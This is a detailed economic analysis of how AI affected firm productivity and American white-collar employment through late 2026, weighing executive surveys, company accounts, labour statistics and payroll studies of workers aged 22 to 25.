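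About 69 per cent of the firms used AI, most often to generate text. Yet more than 90 per cent of executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89 per cent reported no effect on productivity, which the survey defined as sales per employee. The February abstract by Yotzov and colleagues gave both shares as "over 80%", so readers may see either set of figures. On average, executives thought AI had raised productivity by 0.29 per cent over the three years and left employment almost unchanged.

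Nearly a third of the firms did not use AI, so these results don't mean that it failed at nine-tenths of the firms that tried it. If every firm that reported an effect on productivity was a user, about 16 per cent of users had noticed one.

The same executives expected AI to have larger effects over the next three years, on average raising productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent, and cutting employment by 0.7 per cent. A firm with 1,000 employees and $200 million in sales would then have seven fewer employees and $1.6 million more in sales. American executives expected larger effects, with productivity up 2.3 per cent and employment down 1.2 per cent. British executives who expected their workforces to shrink thought about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, which fits Lisa Simon's view that AI mainly affects recruitment. American employees, whom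 the researchers surveyed separately, expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent.

The averages depend on how the researchers turned answers into numbers. Executives chose between ranges, and the researchers counted any change of up to 5 per cent as 2.5 per cent and any larger change as 7.5 per cent. For employment, 18 per cent of firms expected a small fall and 8 per cent a large one. Those falls alone average 1.05 per cent across all firms, and including the firms that expected employment to grow reduces the average fall to about 0.7 per cent.

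This scale counts a cut of over 40 per cent, like Block's, as 7.5 per cent. If the firms that expected large falls cut 20 per cent of their staff on average, the overall decline would be about 1.7 per cent instead of 0.7. The survey is therefore better evidence about the typical firm than about total job losses, since a few firms could account for most of those losses. It could understate very large productivity gains in the same way.

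The forecasts deserve some trust because executives on the American and British panels have predicted their firms' sales and employment a year ahead quite accurately. But it is harder to predict how much of a change over three years will be due to AI. In early 2025, British executives told Yotzov and colleagues that they expected AI to cut employment by 0.8 per cent. Less than a year later, the figure was 1.4 per cent. Because the expectation changed so quickly, it is weak evidence of how AI will affect employment by 2028.

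### Perceived gains and revenue

For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American executives, most of them chief financial officers, around the end of 2025. They measured productivity in two ways. They asked directly how much AI had changed output per worker. They also asked how much it had changed revenue and employment, and subtracted the percentage change in employment from the percentage change in revenue. If AI raised a firm's revenue by 1 per cent and cut its workforce by 0.5 per cent, for example, the implied gain in revenue per worker was 1.5 per cent.

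| Year | Gain that executives perceived | Gain implied by revenue and employment |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 2026 (expected) | 3.0% | 1.8% |

The productivity gain that executives perceived from AI in 2025 was three times as large as the gain implied by their own answers about revenue and jobs. The researchers think the difference is mostly delay, because a team may work faster for some time before the firm sells more. They point out that the perceived gain for 2025 is about the same as the implied gain for 2026. However, the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives in the same survey. If they overestimated what AI had already done, they probably overestimated 2026 revenue too.

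Revenue can also understate what workers produce when competition leads firms to pass the gains on to customers. If every accountancy firm uses AI to prepare tax returns in half the time and then halves its price, each accountant completes twice as many returns for the same revenue.

The survey gives little evidence that firms become more productive by using AI to cut labour costs. Firms that invested in AI largely to develop products expected an implied gain in 2026 about 1.2 percentage points higher than other investors in AI. The difference was 1.1 points for firms that wanted to reach or serve customers better, and 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero, for those that wanted to reduce labour costs. These are correlations, and cost-cutting may take longer to raise productivity, but they suggest that much of the early benefit came from selling more.

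The executives' answers, weighted to represent the American economy, imply that AI would reduce employment by about 502,000 jobs in 2026, or less than 0.4 per cent. Firms with at least 500 employees expected to shrink, while smaller firms expected to grow slightly. More than three-quarters of the expected losses were in finance and in services that employ many graduates.

Baslandze and colleagues gave the same estimate of job losses in both versions of their paper but described it differently. In March 2026, they wrote that they found "little evidence of near-term aggregate employment declines". In the May revision, they wrote that companies on net expected small declines. The firmer wording is reasonable because the range of uncertainty had narrowed from between 78,000 and 925,000 jobs to between 262,000 and 741,000. Neither range includes zero, so even the March figures pointed to a decline.

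The forecast is about three and a half times the 142,393 AI-attributed cuts that Challenger counted in the first eleven months of 2026. Both figures could be accurate, because Challenger's count leaves out unfilled jobs and unannounced cuts. The executives may also have expected too much of AI, as respondents to McKinsey's survey had the year before.

Most firms had invested little in AI. The median large firm planned to spend $258 per employee on it in 2026, mostly on items such as subscriptions and training. So little spending is unlikely to have transformed output.

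### What company accounts show

Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, used the accounts of listed firms worldwide from 2010 to 2025 rather than executives' estimates. To identify which firms used AI, they searched the transcripts of 340,361 earnings calls, in which executives present results to investors. They then used a language model to classify whether each passage described actual use. This included companies that had launched a customer service bot, for example, but not those whose executives only said that AI was on everyone's mind. In a test on 500 sentences, the model's classifications matched those of human readers 87 per cent of the time. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had described using AI in two consecutive quarters.

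Firms that adopted AI were already larger and growing faster than other firms, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Rice and Guerrini therefore paired each of 1,296 adopters with a firm in the same broad sector that had never reported using AI. The two firms in each pair were similar in size, profit margins, debts and recent growth before the adopter began using AI.

They then carried out an event study, which lines up all the pairs by the quarter of adoption and tracks the difference between the two firms before and after. Suppose both firms in a pair were adding 4 per cent to their workforce each year. After one adopts AI, its growth slows to 2 per cent while the other's slows to 2.7 per cent. The estimated effect of adoption is a reduction of 0.7 percentage points, because anything that slowed both firms equally cancels out. Employment at the paired firms had been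 growing at similar rates before adoption, which makes the comparison more credible.

The results changed around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The table gives the difference in annual growth, in percentage points, between adopters and their matched firms.

| Measure | Before late 2022 | From late 2022 to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | −0.3 (could be chance) | −0.7 |
| Revenue | −1.8 | +0.7 (could be chance) |
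| Revenue per employee | −1.4 | +1.6 (marginal) |

The gain of 1.6 points a year in revenue per employee is only marginally significant, though it would be large if it lasted. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 3.3 points. Nearly half of the gain comes from slower growth in employment, and the rest comes from a rise in revenue that could be due to chance. Outsourcing could also account for part of the gain.

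The effect on employment is modest. A firm with 10,000 employees would have about 70 fewer after a year than otherwise, whereas Block cut more than 4,000 jobs. In a March 2026 draft, which used different matching and a looser definition of adoption, Rice and Guerrini found employment growth about 1.1 percentage points lower and no clear change in revenue per employee. The employment slowdown appears with both methods, so the evidence for it is firmer than the evidence for a productivity gain, which depends more on the method.

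Matching cannot control for plans that do not yet show up in a firm's accounts. Suppose a company decides to close an office and, knowing that investors will ask about the cuts, starts to describe its AI projects on earnings calls. Rice and Guerrini would record it as an adopter just before its employment fell, even if AI had nothing to do with the closure. Executives have good reasons to credit AI for job cuts, so this may have happened fairly often. A firm that is losing customers might also install AI as part of a wider effort to save money, in which case falling demand would cause both the adoption and the job losses.

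Interest rates also rose sharply around the time that ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms had over-hired. Over the whole period, excluding American technology firms shrinks the estimated effect on employment growth from about −1.0 to −0.8 points, so those firms don't explain all of the effect. Other pressures to cut costs may still have affected adopters more than the firms they were matched with.

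*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, in its version of 18 November 2026, found that the large American companies that used AI most had higher profit margins, but their revenue per employee was not clearly different from that of the others. The study uses annual reports filed with the securities regulator from 2016 to 2025, which should be more reliable than press releases because false statements in them carry legal risks. By 2025, 11 per cent of the companies had made AI a core part of their business and another 10 per cent used it in production.

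This doesn't necessarily contradict the gain Rice and Guerrini found after late 2022. They also found no clear effect on revenue per employee when they combined all years, because losses before ChatGPT offset gains after it. A study that treats 2016 to 2025 as one period could miss the same change.

The choice of output measure can reverse the result. In finance, *From Clerks to Agentic-AI* (2026) found that firms that wrote more about AI in their filings had lower revenue per employee but managed more assets per employee. An asset manager that cuts its fees to attract more money could show both patterns, whether or not it used AI.

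European evidence on hiring is more favourable. Economists at the European Central Bank reported in early 2026 that euro-area firms using AI heavily were more likely than others to be hiring. But growing firms may be more willing to invest in AI, so the finding is good evidence that AI use and hiring can go together, not that AI causes the hiring. When Rice and Guerrini compared adopters with other firms without matching them, the difference in employment growth almost disappeared, because adopters had been growing faster to begin with.

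### Why faster work on one task may not raise output

Experiments on single tasks have found much larger gains than any of these studies of whole firms. In the trials that Rice and Guerrini summarise, AI raised the productivity of customer support agents by 15 per cent, cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40 per cent and let programmers complete 26 per cent more tasks. There are several reasons why these gains may not show up in a firm's accounts.

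People spend only part of their time on any one task. Suppose a programmer spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, and AI lets them write 26 per cent more per hour. The same code now takes 9.5 hours, which saves about 6 per cent of the week. If the programmer spends an extra hour checking the AI's work, the saving falls to less than 4 per cent.

Firms can't easily avoid checking AI's work, because AI does well on some tasks and badly on others that look similar. In one trial, consultants who used AI on a task beyond its abilities were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. Managers who don't know in advance which tasks AI will do badly have to pay someone to review its work on all of them.

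Even if AI saves time after workers check its output, customers may not benefit. If a security team can approve only one release a month, for example, faster programmers lengthen the queue for review. The review is a bottleneck, so the firm gains little until it speeds that up too.

Employees may also use the time AI saves them for something that brings in no revenue. In a six-month trial with 7,137 office workers, those who used Microsoft's AI assistant spent two fewer hours a week on email, but the researchers detected no change in the number or type of tasks they did. The Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* cites evidence that workers spend the time they save on new assignments. These assignments may be worthwhile, but the firm's costs fall only if it can combine many small time savings into whole jobs to cut, which is the messy redesign that Peter Cappelli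 describes.

Firms can save more easily when they buy tasks one at a time. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) found that the businesses most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of labour with about three cents of AI spending. Relying on online marketplaces, where a business can order a single piece of work from a freelancer, made this substitution more likely. A business that stops ordering product descriptions from a freelancer saves the whole fee at once and has no job to redesign. However, the spending comparison doesn't show whether the AI's work was as good, and it leaves out the time employees spent directing it.

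Firms also have to retrain staff, organise their data and redesign how people work together. As a result, measured productivity can fall while a firm prepares to use a new technology and rise later. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described this pattern in 2021 as the productivity J-curve, after the shape of its graph.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees and sales of $20 million, or $200,000 per employee. It takes ten people off their normal work for a year to train colleagues and redesign procedures. Sales fall to $18 million, or $180,000 per employee, a drop of 10 per cent. The training and new procedures are valuable, but the accounts record the ten people's pay as an ordinary cost. The next year they return to their old jobs and everyone is 8 per cent more productive than at the start, so sales per employee reach $216,000, up 20 per cent from the year before.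 The accounts therefore understate productivity during the preparation and overstate its growth afterwards.

The J-curve is a reasonable explanation for weak early results, but it can also be used to excuse any failure. An AI project that will pay off in three years can look the same in its first year as one that never will. To tell them apart, investors need evidence of progress other than revenue, such as falling error rates or more cases resolved per hour.

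Rice and Guerrini interpret their results as a J-curve, with a dip before ChatGPT and the start of an upswing after it. This fits the firms that adopted AI early. But many of the firms behind the later figures adopted AI only after ChatGPT appeared, so if the J-curve applied to them, they should still have been in the dip. Better AI tools that need less preparation may be a simpler explanation for their results. The S&P 500 study also found a J-curve, in profit margins, as companies moved from no use of AI to deep use. However, profitable companies can more easily afford deep use, so the higher margins at that stage may partly reflect which companies reached it.

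### Whether layoffs reduce the gains

Ma's alternative explanation for the weak results is that layoffs attributed to AI make the remaining employees less willing to use it. He and his colleagues examined millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor and the financial results of American public companies. Comments about AI were much more negative than reviews in general, especially after AI layoffs, and job security was the main complaint. Companies where employees felt worse about AI had lower productivity, but managers' optimism was not significantly related to productivity.

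Ma concludes that the layoffs are self-defeating, which is true only if they worsen employees' feelings about AI and those feelings lower productivity. The evidence that layoffs worsen these feelings is fairly strong, because the feelings decline after the announcements. AI may not be the reason, though, since layoffs of every kind upset the people who remain. Glassdoor has found that layoffs in general increase active disengagement by 26 per cent and the number of employees looking for other jobs by 40 per cent. Employees can also worry about AI without any layoffs. Wei Cai of Columbia Business School found that concerns about job security rose after ChatGPT's release at firms more exposed to the technology.

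It is harder to show that bad feelings lower productivity. Employees may be unhappy because their company is failing. A poor AI system could also both slow people down and annoy them, and Ma's reviewers did complain about missing training and doubt whether AI helped. In both cases, productivity and sentiment would fall together even if sentiment had no effect on productivity. Reviewers also choose to post, so they may differ from their colleagues. For this reason, Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) warns that a similar analysis of Glassdoor reviews of S&P 500 companies does not represent the whole workforce.

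Other research makes Ma's explanation plausible. Hans De Witte, an emeritus professor of work psychology at KU Leuven, told Fortune (2026) that insecurity lowers performance and that there was "massive empirical evidence" against the belief that frightened employees work harder. An experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) found that workers thought relying on AI would make them look bad to future employers, and that this concern reduced their productivity. The experiment didn't study layoffs, but employees who fear for their jobs have even more reason to worry about how they look.

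As with share prices, a better test would compare similar layoffs that companies explained differently. If productivity later grew more slowly at the companies that blamed AI, Ma's case would be much stronger. For now, layoffs probably hinder the use of AI somewhat, but nobody has shown that the harm is large enough to cancel the gains. Executives who expect AI layoffs to save money should still allow for that harm, particularly if the plan depends on the remaining staff teaching the system how they work.

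### The evidence in late 2026

Some more recent evidence shows little change at the typical company. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, from August, found that 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. AI systems had improved greatly over that period, but this had not yet led more companies to report an effect. The figure could still hide progress, because a company that gained 1 per cent one year and 5 per cent the next would be counted the same way in both years.

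National statistics are no clearer. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI in the United States "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centres had raised American output by about 0.3 per cent, but this increase comes from spending on AI and would appear even if the finished data centres helped nobody work faster.

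Faster productivity growth in industries suited to AI would not prove that AI was the cause, either. Christos Makridis of Arizona State University and his colleagues found that productivity did grow faster in these industries, but starting in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Earlier kinds of AI may have contributed, and so may remote work, which was spreading through many of the same office jobs at the time.

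The national figures are also too coarse to detect effects as small as those that executives reported. A gain of 0.29 per cent over three years is about 0.1 percentage points a year, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary revisions to the data. American executives expect gains by the end of 2028 that amount to about 0.75 points a year. That would be a large addition to long-run growth of around 2 per cent, so if it has not appeared in the statistics by then, the executives were probably wrong.

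OpenAI's own figures show how much more AI can do at a company that uses it heavily. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them, up from 23 per cent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

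This is a rapid improvement, but it doesn't measure output per worker. Someone still has to choose the tasks, find out which attempts failed and do that work another way. The AI is also expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of it a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days, although running its own models costs OpenAI less. The daily figure is more than nine times what the median large firm in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues planned to spend per employee in all of 2026. Few companies could justify such spending for an ordinary office job, so OpenAI's results are better evidence of what AI can do than of what it would be worth to other companies.

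Neither Rice and Guerrini nor the S&P 500 study tests the models of late 2026, because the accounts they used end in 2025. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey twice a year, which should show fairly soon whether more than one executive in ten has noticed an effect.

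## What employment data show for white-collar workers

American employment data through November 2026 show no mass displacement of white-collar workers by AI. But employment of people in their early twenties has fallen in the occupations where AI could do the most work, largely because employers are hiring fewer of them. Economists disagree about how much of this decline AI has caused.

### Unemployment and payrolls

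The American unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier. Yet Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the number of jobs fell by 6,000 that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The unemployment rate could still fall because it counts only people who have a job or are looking for one, and this group, the labour force, shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by 1 million over the year. If those 1 million people had all still been looking for work, the rate would have been about 4.6 per cent. That is an upper limit, since many of them will have retired, gone back to study or left the country.

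Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, called the November report "awesomely strong". In his view, employers could not add jobs because most people who want work already have it. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) suggests instead that high interest rates and inflation may be making employers cautious. Neither explanation depends on AI, and the pay data fit the second one better. Hourly wages rose 3 per cent over the year while prices rose 3.7 per cent, and employers competing for scarce workers would normally have to offer larger raises.

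The national unemployment rate can stay low while a few occupations lose many jobs, because those occupations are a small part of the economy. The information industry, which includes publishing, film, telecoms and much of the software business, employs 2.7 million people, or under 2 per cent of the total. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, it lost 119,000 jobs in the year to October 2026. Even if all 119,000 people had become and stayed unemployed, the national rate would have risen by only 0.07 percentage points. Private education and health services added 525,000 jobs in the same year. Few laid-off programmers become nurses, but these gains still raise total employment, and a programmer who takes a lower-paid job in a shop counts as employed.

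### Layoffs and hiring by industry

The table compares three industries that employ many white-collar workers with the whole economy. The layoff and hiring rates are monthly percentages of employment from two Bureau of Labor Statistics releases, *Layoffs and discharges levels and rates by industry and region, seasonally adjusted* and *Hires levels and rates by industry and region, seasonally adjusted*. The job figures predate small revisions that the bureau published in December.

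| Industry | Jobs, October 2026 | Change in a year | Layoff rate, September 2025 and 2026 | Hiring rate, September 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 2.73 million | −4.2% | 1.3%, 1.7% | 2.5%, 3.4% |
| Financial activities | 9.09 million | −1.1% | 0.6%, 0.6% | 2.3%, 1.7% |
| Professional and business services | 22.60 million | +1.2% | 2.0%, 1.9% | 4.5%, 4.1% |
| All industries | 159.29 million | +0.6% | 1.1%, 1.0% | 3.3%, 3.4% |

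Layoffs have clearly risen only in the information sector. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, noted that the sector's layoff rate rose from 1.3 per cent in March 2025 to 2.4 per cent in March 2026, the largest increase of any sector. By September it had fallen to 1.7 per cent. Across the economy, layoffs fell by 223,000 between September 2025 and September 2026, just above the 219,000 threshold for statistical significance in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges estimated rate and level changes*.

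Finance and insurance companies have cut back almost entirely by hiring fewer people. They hired 104,000 people in September 2026, compared with 152,000 a year earlier, while their layoffs rose only from 37,000 to 39,000. Companies using AI to manage without replacing workers who leave could explain this pattern, but so could high interest rates reducing the demand for mortgages.

These figures come from a sample of employers, so small changes may be due to chance. In the information industry, a month-to-month change in the layoff rate must reach 0.7 percentage points to be statistically significant, according to the bureau's test for April and May 2026. For the hiring rate, the threshold is 1.1 points, according to the bureau's *Hires estimated rate and level changes*. By that standard, the industry's rise in hiring between the two Septembers could be due to chance.

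Like Challenger, the bureau groups these jobs by industry, not occupation. Professional and business services include cleaners and security guards as well as lawyers and consultants, so the total can rise while office jobs decline.

The most recent figures are better for white-collar workers. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that vacancies rose in October by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. The national hiring rate did not change, though, and vacancies help workers only when employers fill them. Generative AI may also make vacancies less informative, since it lets employers write advertisements with little effort for jobs they have little intention of filling.

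### Workers aged 22 to 25

The best-known evidence of an effect comes from payroll records, which show workers' ages and occupations as well as their industries. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. It follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time employees a month.

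They divided occupations into fifths by AI exposure, estimated from how many of each occupation's tasks a large language model could affect. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment across all ages grew by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth and about 6 per cent in the whole sample, a mild slowdown at most.

The difference is much larger among workers aged 22 to 25. Between 2022 and 2026, their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues describe this as a 19 per cent shortfall, because the exposed occupations had 89 young workers for every 110 they would have had if they had grown as fast as the others. The shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

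The earlier headline figures, 13 per cent and then 16 per cent, came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes affecting each firm as a whole. The 19 per cent figure comes from a different method, so it is not directly comparable with them. Measured by the same method throughout, the increase is four points in eleven months.

The 19 per cent shortfall is measured relative to less exposed occupations, so it is not the share of young people's jobs that AI has eliminated. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 1,000 young people. If employers in exposed occupations then hire 50 fewer, and all 50 find work in less exposed ones, employment becomes 950 and 1,050. Employment in exposed occupations is now 9.5 per cent lower than in less exposed ones, although exposed occupations lost only 5 per cent of their jobs and nobody is out of work. Some of the growth in less exposed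 jobs may have happened this way. That would harm people who trained for different work, but less than losing a tenth of the jobs would.

Two further findings suggest that AI contributed to the declines. The declines are concentrated in occupations where, according to usage records for Anthropic's model Claude, people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with tasks they still do themselves. Young workers have also lost ground in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, the kind people learn from textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers have gained in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. A language model trained on text should be better at replacing codified knowledge than tacit knowledge.

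*No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's summary of their own work, lists several weaknesses in the evidence. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. After they improved how they match job titles to occupations, the estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to the choice of method. They call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

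The education result is particularly hard to interpret. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so anything that hurts graduates in general would look like an effect of AI exposure. But if AI replaces what people learn at university, controlling for education would remove part of AI's effect from the estimate.

### Evidence that the trouble began before ChatGPT

If ChatGPT and its successors caused the decline, it should have started or sharply worsened after November 2022. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues found that it started earlier, in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (January 2026, revised October). Co-author Lisa Simon of Revelio Labs has elsewhere credited AI with enabling much of the decline in hiring.

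One study used monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate how likely people in each of 22 broad occupational groups were to be claiming benefits. Construction was the group least exposed to AI, and computing and mathematics was the most exposed. Workers in highly exposed occupations are usually 20 to 80 per cent less likely to be claiming than those in unexposed ones. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and disappeared in some quarters from 2023 to 2025. However, the risk for exposed workers levelled off after the release, when an effect of AI should have been growing.

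Frank and colleagues then tested interest rates as an explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. When they left rates out of their model, exposed workers seemed to face a large extra risk after November 2022. When they let exposed occupations respond differently to interest rates, that extra risk was no longer significant and explained less than 0.1 per cent of the variation. Studies that date the effect of AI from ChatGPT's release and ignore interest rates could therefore attribute the effect of higher rates to AI.

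This test can't easily separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates, which rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, just as AI was spreading. Unemployment insurance claims also miss graduates looking for their first job, who are central to the dispute but usually can't claim.

Frank and colleagues used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles to study graduates. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered jobs highly exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier classes, and the gap opened months or even a year before ChatGPT's release. This finding is the hardest to reconcile with the view that AI caused the whole decline, because it concerns new hires directly. But the job records end in December 2024, the year in which the adjusted decline in the payroll data first becomes notable. The LinkedIn data therefore provide strong evidence about what started the decline but very little about why the gap has widened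 since.

They also matched graduates to the syllabi of university courses. After ChatGPT's release, among graduates who entered highly exposed occupations, those whose courses covered more of what language models can do found work faster and earned more in their first job. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that employers no longer want these skills. However, the comparison covers only people who found a job within three years, so it leaves out those who did worst.

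### Danish registers and the Yale Budget Lab

Researchers in Denmark can link surveys of AI use to official records of pay, hours and employment. SIEPR describes a large Danish study in which AI changed how workers divided their time among tasks but did not affect their employment, hours or earnings. Frank and colleagues summarise a second round, in which almost all workers used chatbots in workplaces that supported them, but there was still no measurable effect on earnings. AI users earned more than non-users, but they already did before ChatGPT existed.

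These studies are better than most at separating the effect of AI from differences between the people who use it and those who don't. But people who use chatbots at work already have jobs, so the studies miss those who were never hired. If an employer responds to AI by hiring two trainees instead of three, the study will show that those two kept their jobs and pay, but it won't include the person who would have been the third.

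SIEPR cites the Yale Budget Lab's October 2025 report as evidence that US employment in highly exposed occupations was fairly stable. This is consistent with the payroll study, in which total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4 per cent. People aged 22 to 25 are a small part of any occupation's workforce, so their numbers can fall by a tenth while the total hardly changes. Few of these researchers believe that AI has emptied whole occupations. They disagree mainly about what caused the decline in young workers' employment.

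### Interest rates, over-hiring, remote work and offshoring

Higher interest rates make it more expensive to fund projects that will earn money only years later. Software companies depend heavily on such projects, and much of finance depends on lending. Struggling employers usually stop hiring before they lay anyone off, which hurts young people most because they are the ones looking for a first job. So an employment gap between young and experienced workers does not by itself show that AI is the cause.

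Over-hiring during the pandemic would have a similar effect. Job advertisements for software developers fell sharply in 2022 and 2023. A company with too many junior programmers can correct this by hiring none for two years. But this explanation weakens with time because the surplus eventually runs out. SIEPR notes that by July 2026, advertisements for developers had been growing faster than those for other occupations for a year.

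Remote work makes it harder for new staff to learn from colleagues, so it lowers the value of hiring beginners. SIEPR cites new evidence that employers in occupations suited to remote work began to favour experienced recruits after the pandemic. Many of these occupations are also highly exposed to AI, since both remote work and language models suit jobs done on a computer.

Offshoring, or moving work to another country, affects many of the same jobs as AI. If a company can supervise an analyst who works from home in Ohio, it may be able to supervise a cheaper one in India. The American payroll then shrinks as it would if AI did the work. Junior tasks are often the easiest to move because they come with clear instructions.

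Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they account for remote work and each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. They report that it also broadly remains when they consider outsourcing. The gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

The decline was more than the reversal of a pandemic boom. By November 2022, young workers in exposed occupations had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position, so the later losses took them below it.

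Interest rates and over-hiring probably started the decline, and AI has probably contributed more recently. The first two causes do not easily explain why the shortfall grew from 15 to 19 per cent between July 2025 and June 2026, especially in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. But that four-point increase is modest, the sample exaggerates the national gap, and some of the increase may have causes other than AI.

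### How hiring less shrinks a workforce

A company can reduce the number of young people it employs fairly quickly by hiring fewer of them, with no layoffs to announce. Suppose a bank hires 250 people aged 22 every year and each stays until turning 26, so that it has 1,000 employees aged 22 to 25. If it starts hiring 200 a year instead, it will have 950 after one year and 800 after four. That 20 per cent fall is about the size of the shortfall in the payroll data.

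In the example, the bank's older workforce is unaffected for the first four years. After that, fewer of its employees turn 26 each year, so it has fewer experienced staff to promote unless it hires them from elsewhere. A gap could therefore still appear among experienced workers by 2030, even though there is none in 2026.

Chief executives' announcements leave out most of any reduction in hiring because they concern jobs that people already hold. American employers hire about 5.4 million people a month. If AI reduced that by 1 per cent, 54,000 fewer people would be hired each month, more than four times the monthly average of AI-attributed cuts in 2026. The official survey would probably not detect the reduction, since a monthly change in hires has to reach 355,000 to be statistically significant.

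A fall in hiring overstates the loss of jobs when people are also quitting less. Much hiring replaces people who leave, so a company whose staff stay longer needs fewer hires to remain the same size. Irwin reports that the share of workers quitting each month slipped to 2.1 per cent in October 2026. Some of the weakness in hiring is therefore due to employees staying in their jobs, perhaps because they doubt they could find another.

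Layoffs and hiring freezes also tend to hurt people of different ages. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that displaced workers aged 35 and over are hit hardest, and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer. Younger people suffer more from a hiring freeze, and an agreement that protects existing staff from layoffs could shift even more of the adjustment onto them.

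### How large displacement would have to be to show up

The American labour force is about 170.7 million people, so the unemployment rate rises by a tenth of a point only when about 170,700 more people are unemployed at the same time. If 10,000 people lose their jobs to AI every month and each takes five months to find another, about 50,000 of them are out of work at any moment, however long this continues.

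The official unemployment rate comes from a survey of households, and a monthly change of less than about 0.2 percentage points could easily be chance. Even a larger change might have nothing to do with AI, since the rate moved between 4.0 and 4.5 per cent from January 2025 to November 2026. An effect of half a percentage point would be easier to detect. The table assumes that everyone who loses a job to AI looks for work for five months and then finds it.

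| Jobs lost to AI each month | Unemployed at any time as a result | Effect on the unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12,900 (average AI-attributed cuts announced in 2026) | 64,500 | 0.04 points |
| 68,000 | 340,000 | 0.2 points |
| 171,000 | 855,000 | 0.5 points |

AI would have to displace about five times as many people as employers say it does before the unemployment rate could show the effect, and about 13 times as many before the effect matched the rate's recent range. The last row equals roughly a tenth of all layoffs in the country. The unemployment rate would therefore look the same whether chief executives were right about every job cut they have attributed to AI or wrong about all of them.

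The shortfall among young workers could also be hard to see in the national unemployment rate. Suppose, for illustration, that 4 million people aged 22 to 25 would have worked in exposed occupations if employment there had kept pace. A 19 per cent shortfall is 760,000 people. If three-quarters of them took other jobs or stayed in education, the remaining 190,000 would add 0.1 percentage points to the rate.

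The unemployment rate is quite good evidence against very large effects. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could push unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years. Even 10 per cent unemployment would mean 10 million more unemployed people than in November 2026. If we again assume that people take five months to find work, AI would have to displace about 2 million people a month, more than American employers now lay off for all reasons. Nothing close to that has happened, although his forecast runs until 2030.

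### Goldman Sachs's estimates from late 2026

Economists at Goldman Sachs try to detect smaller effects by looking at the industries where companies use AI most. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes their December tracker, which counts 208,000 layoffs companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. The bank's more useful figure comes from a model meant to also include jobs lost without an announcement. As of June, the estimate was a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects.

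The model estimates the net change in jobs, so gains in some places offset losses in others. Its estimate is close to the average number of cuts that employers attribute to AI, but doesn't confirm their claims, because the two figures measure different things. At 11,000 a month, AI would eliminate 132,000 jobs in a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of American employment.

Goldman finds that the losses are in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Industries that use more AI have had higher unemployment and weaker growth in employment outside manufacturing, a relationship the bank calls statistically significant. Falling demand could still explain both the use of AI and the job losses, as it could at individual firms.

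Goldman's assessment has become somewhat firmer over the year. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, quotes an August note that described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". By late October, Goldman said in a memo that they had spread beyond technology to finance, telecoms and administrative services. The weak hiring in finance is consistent with this, but the October rise in finance vacancies is not.

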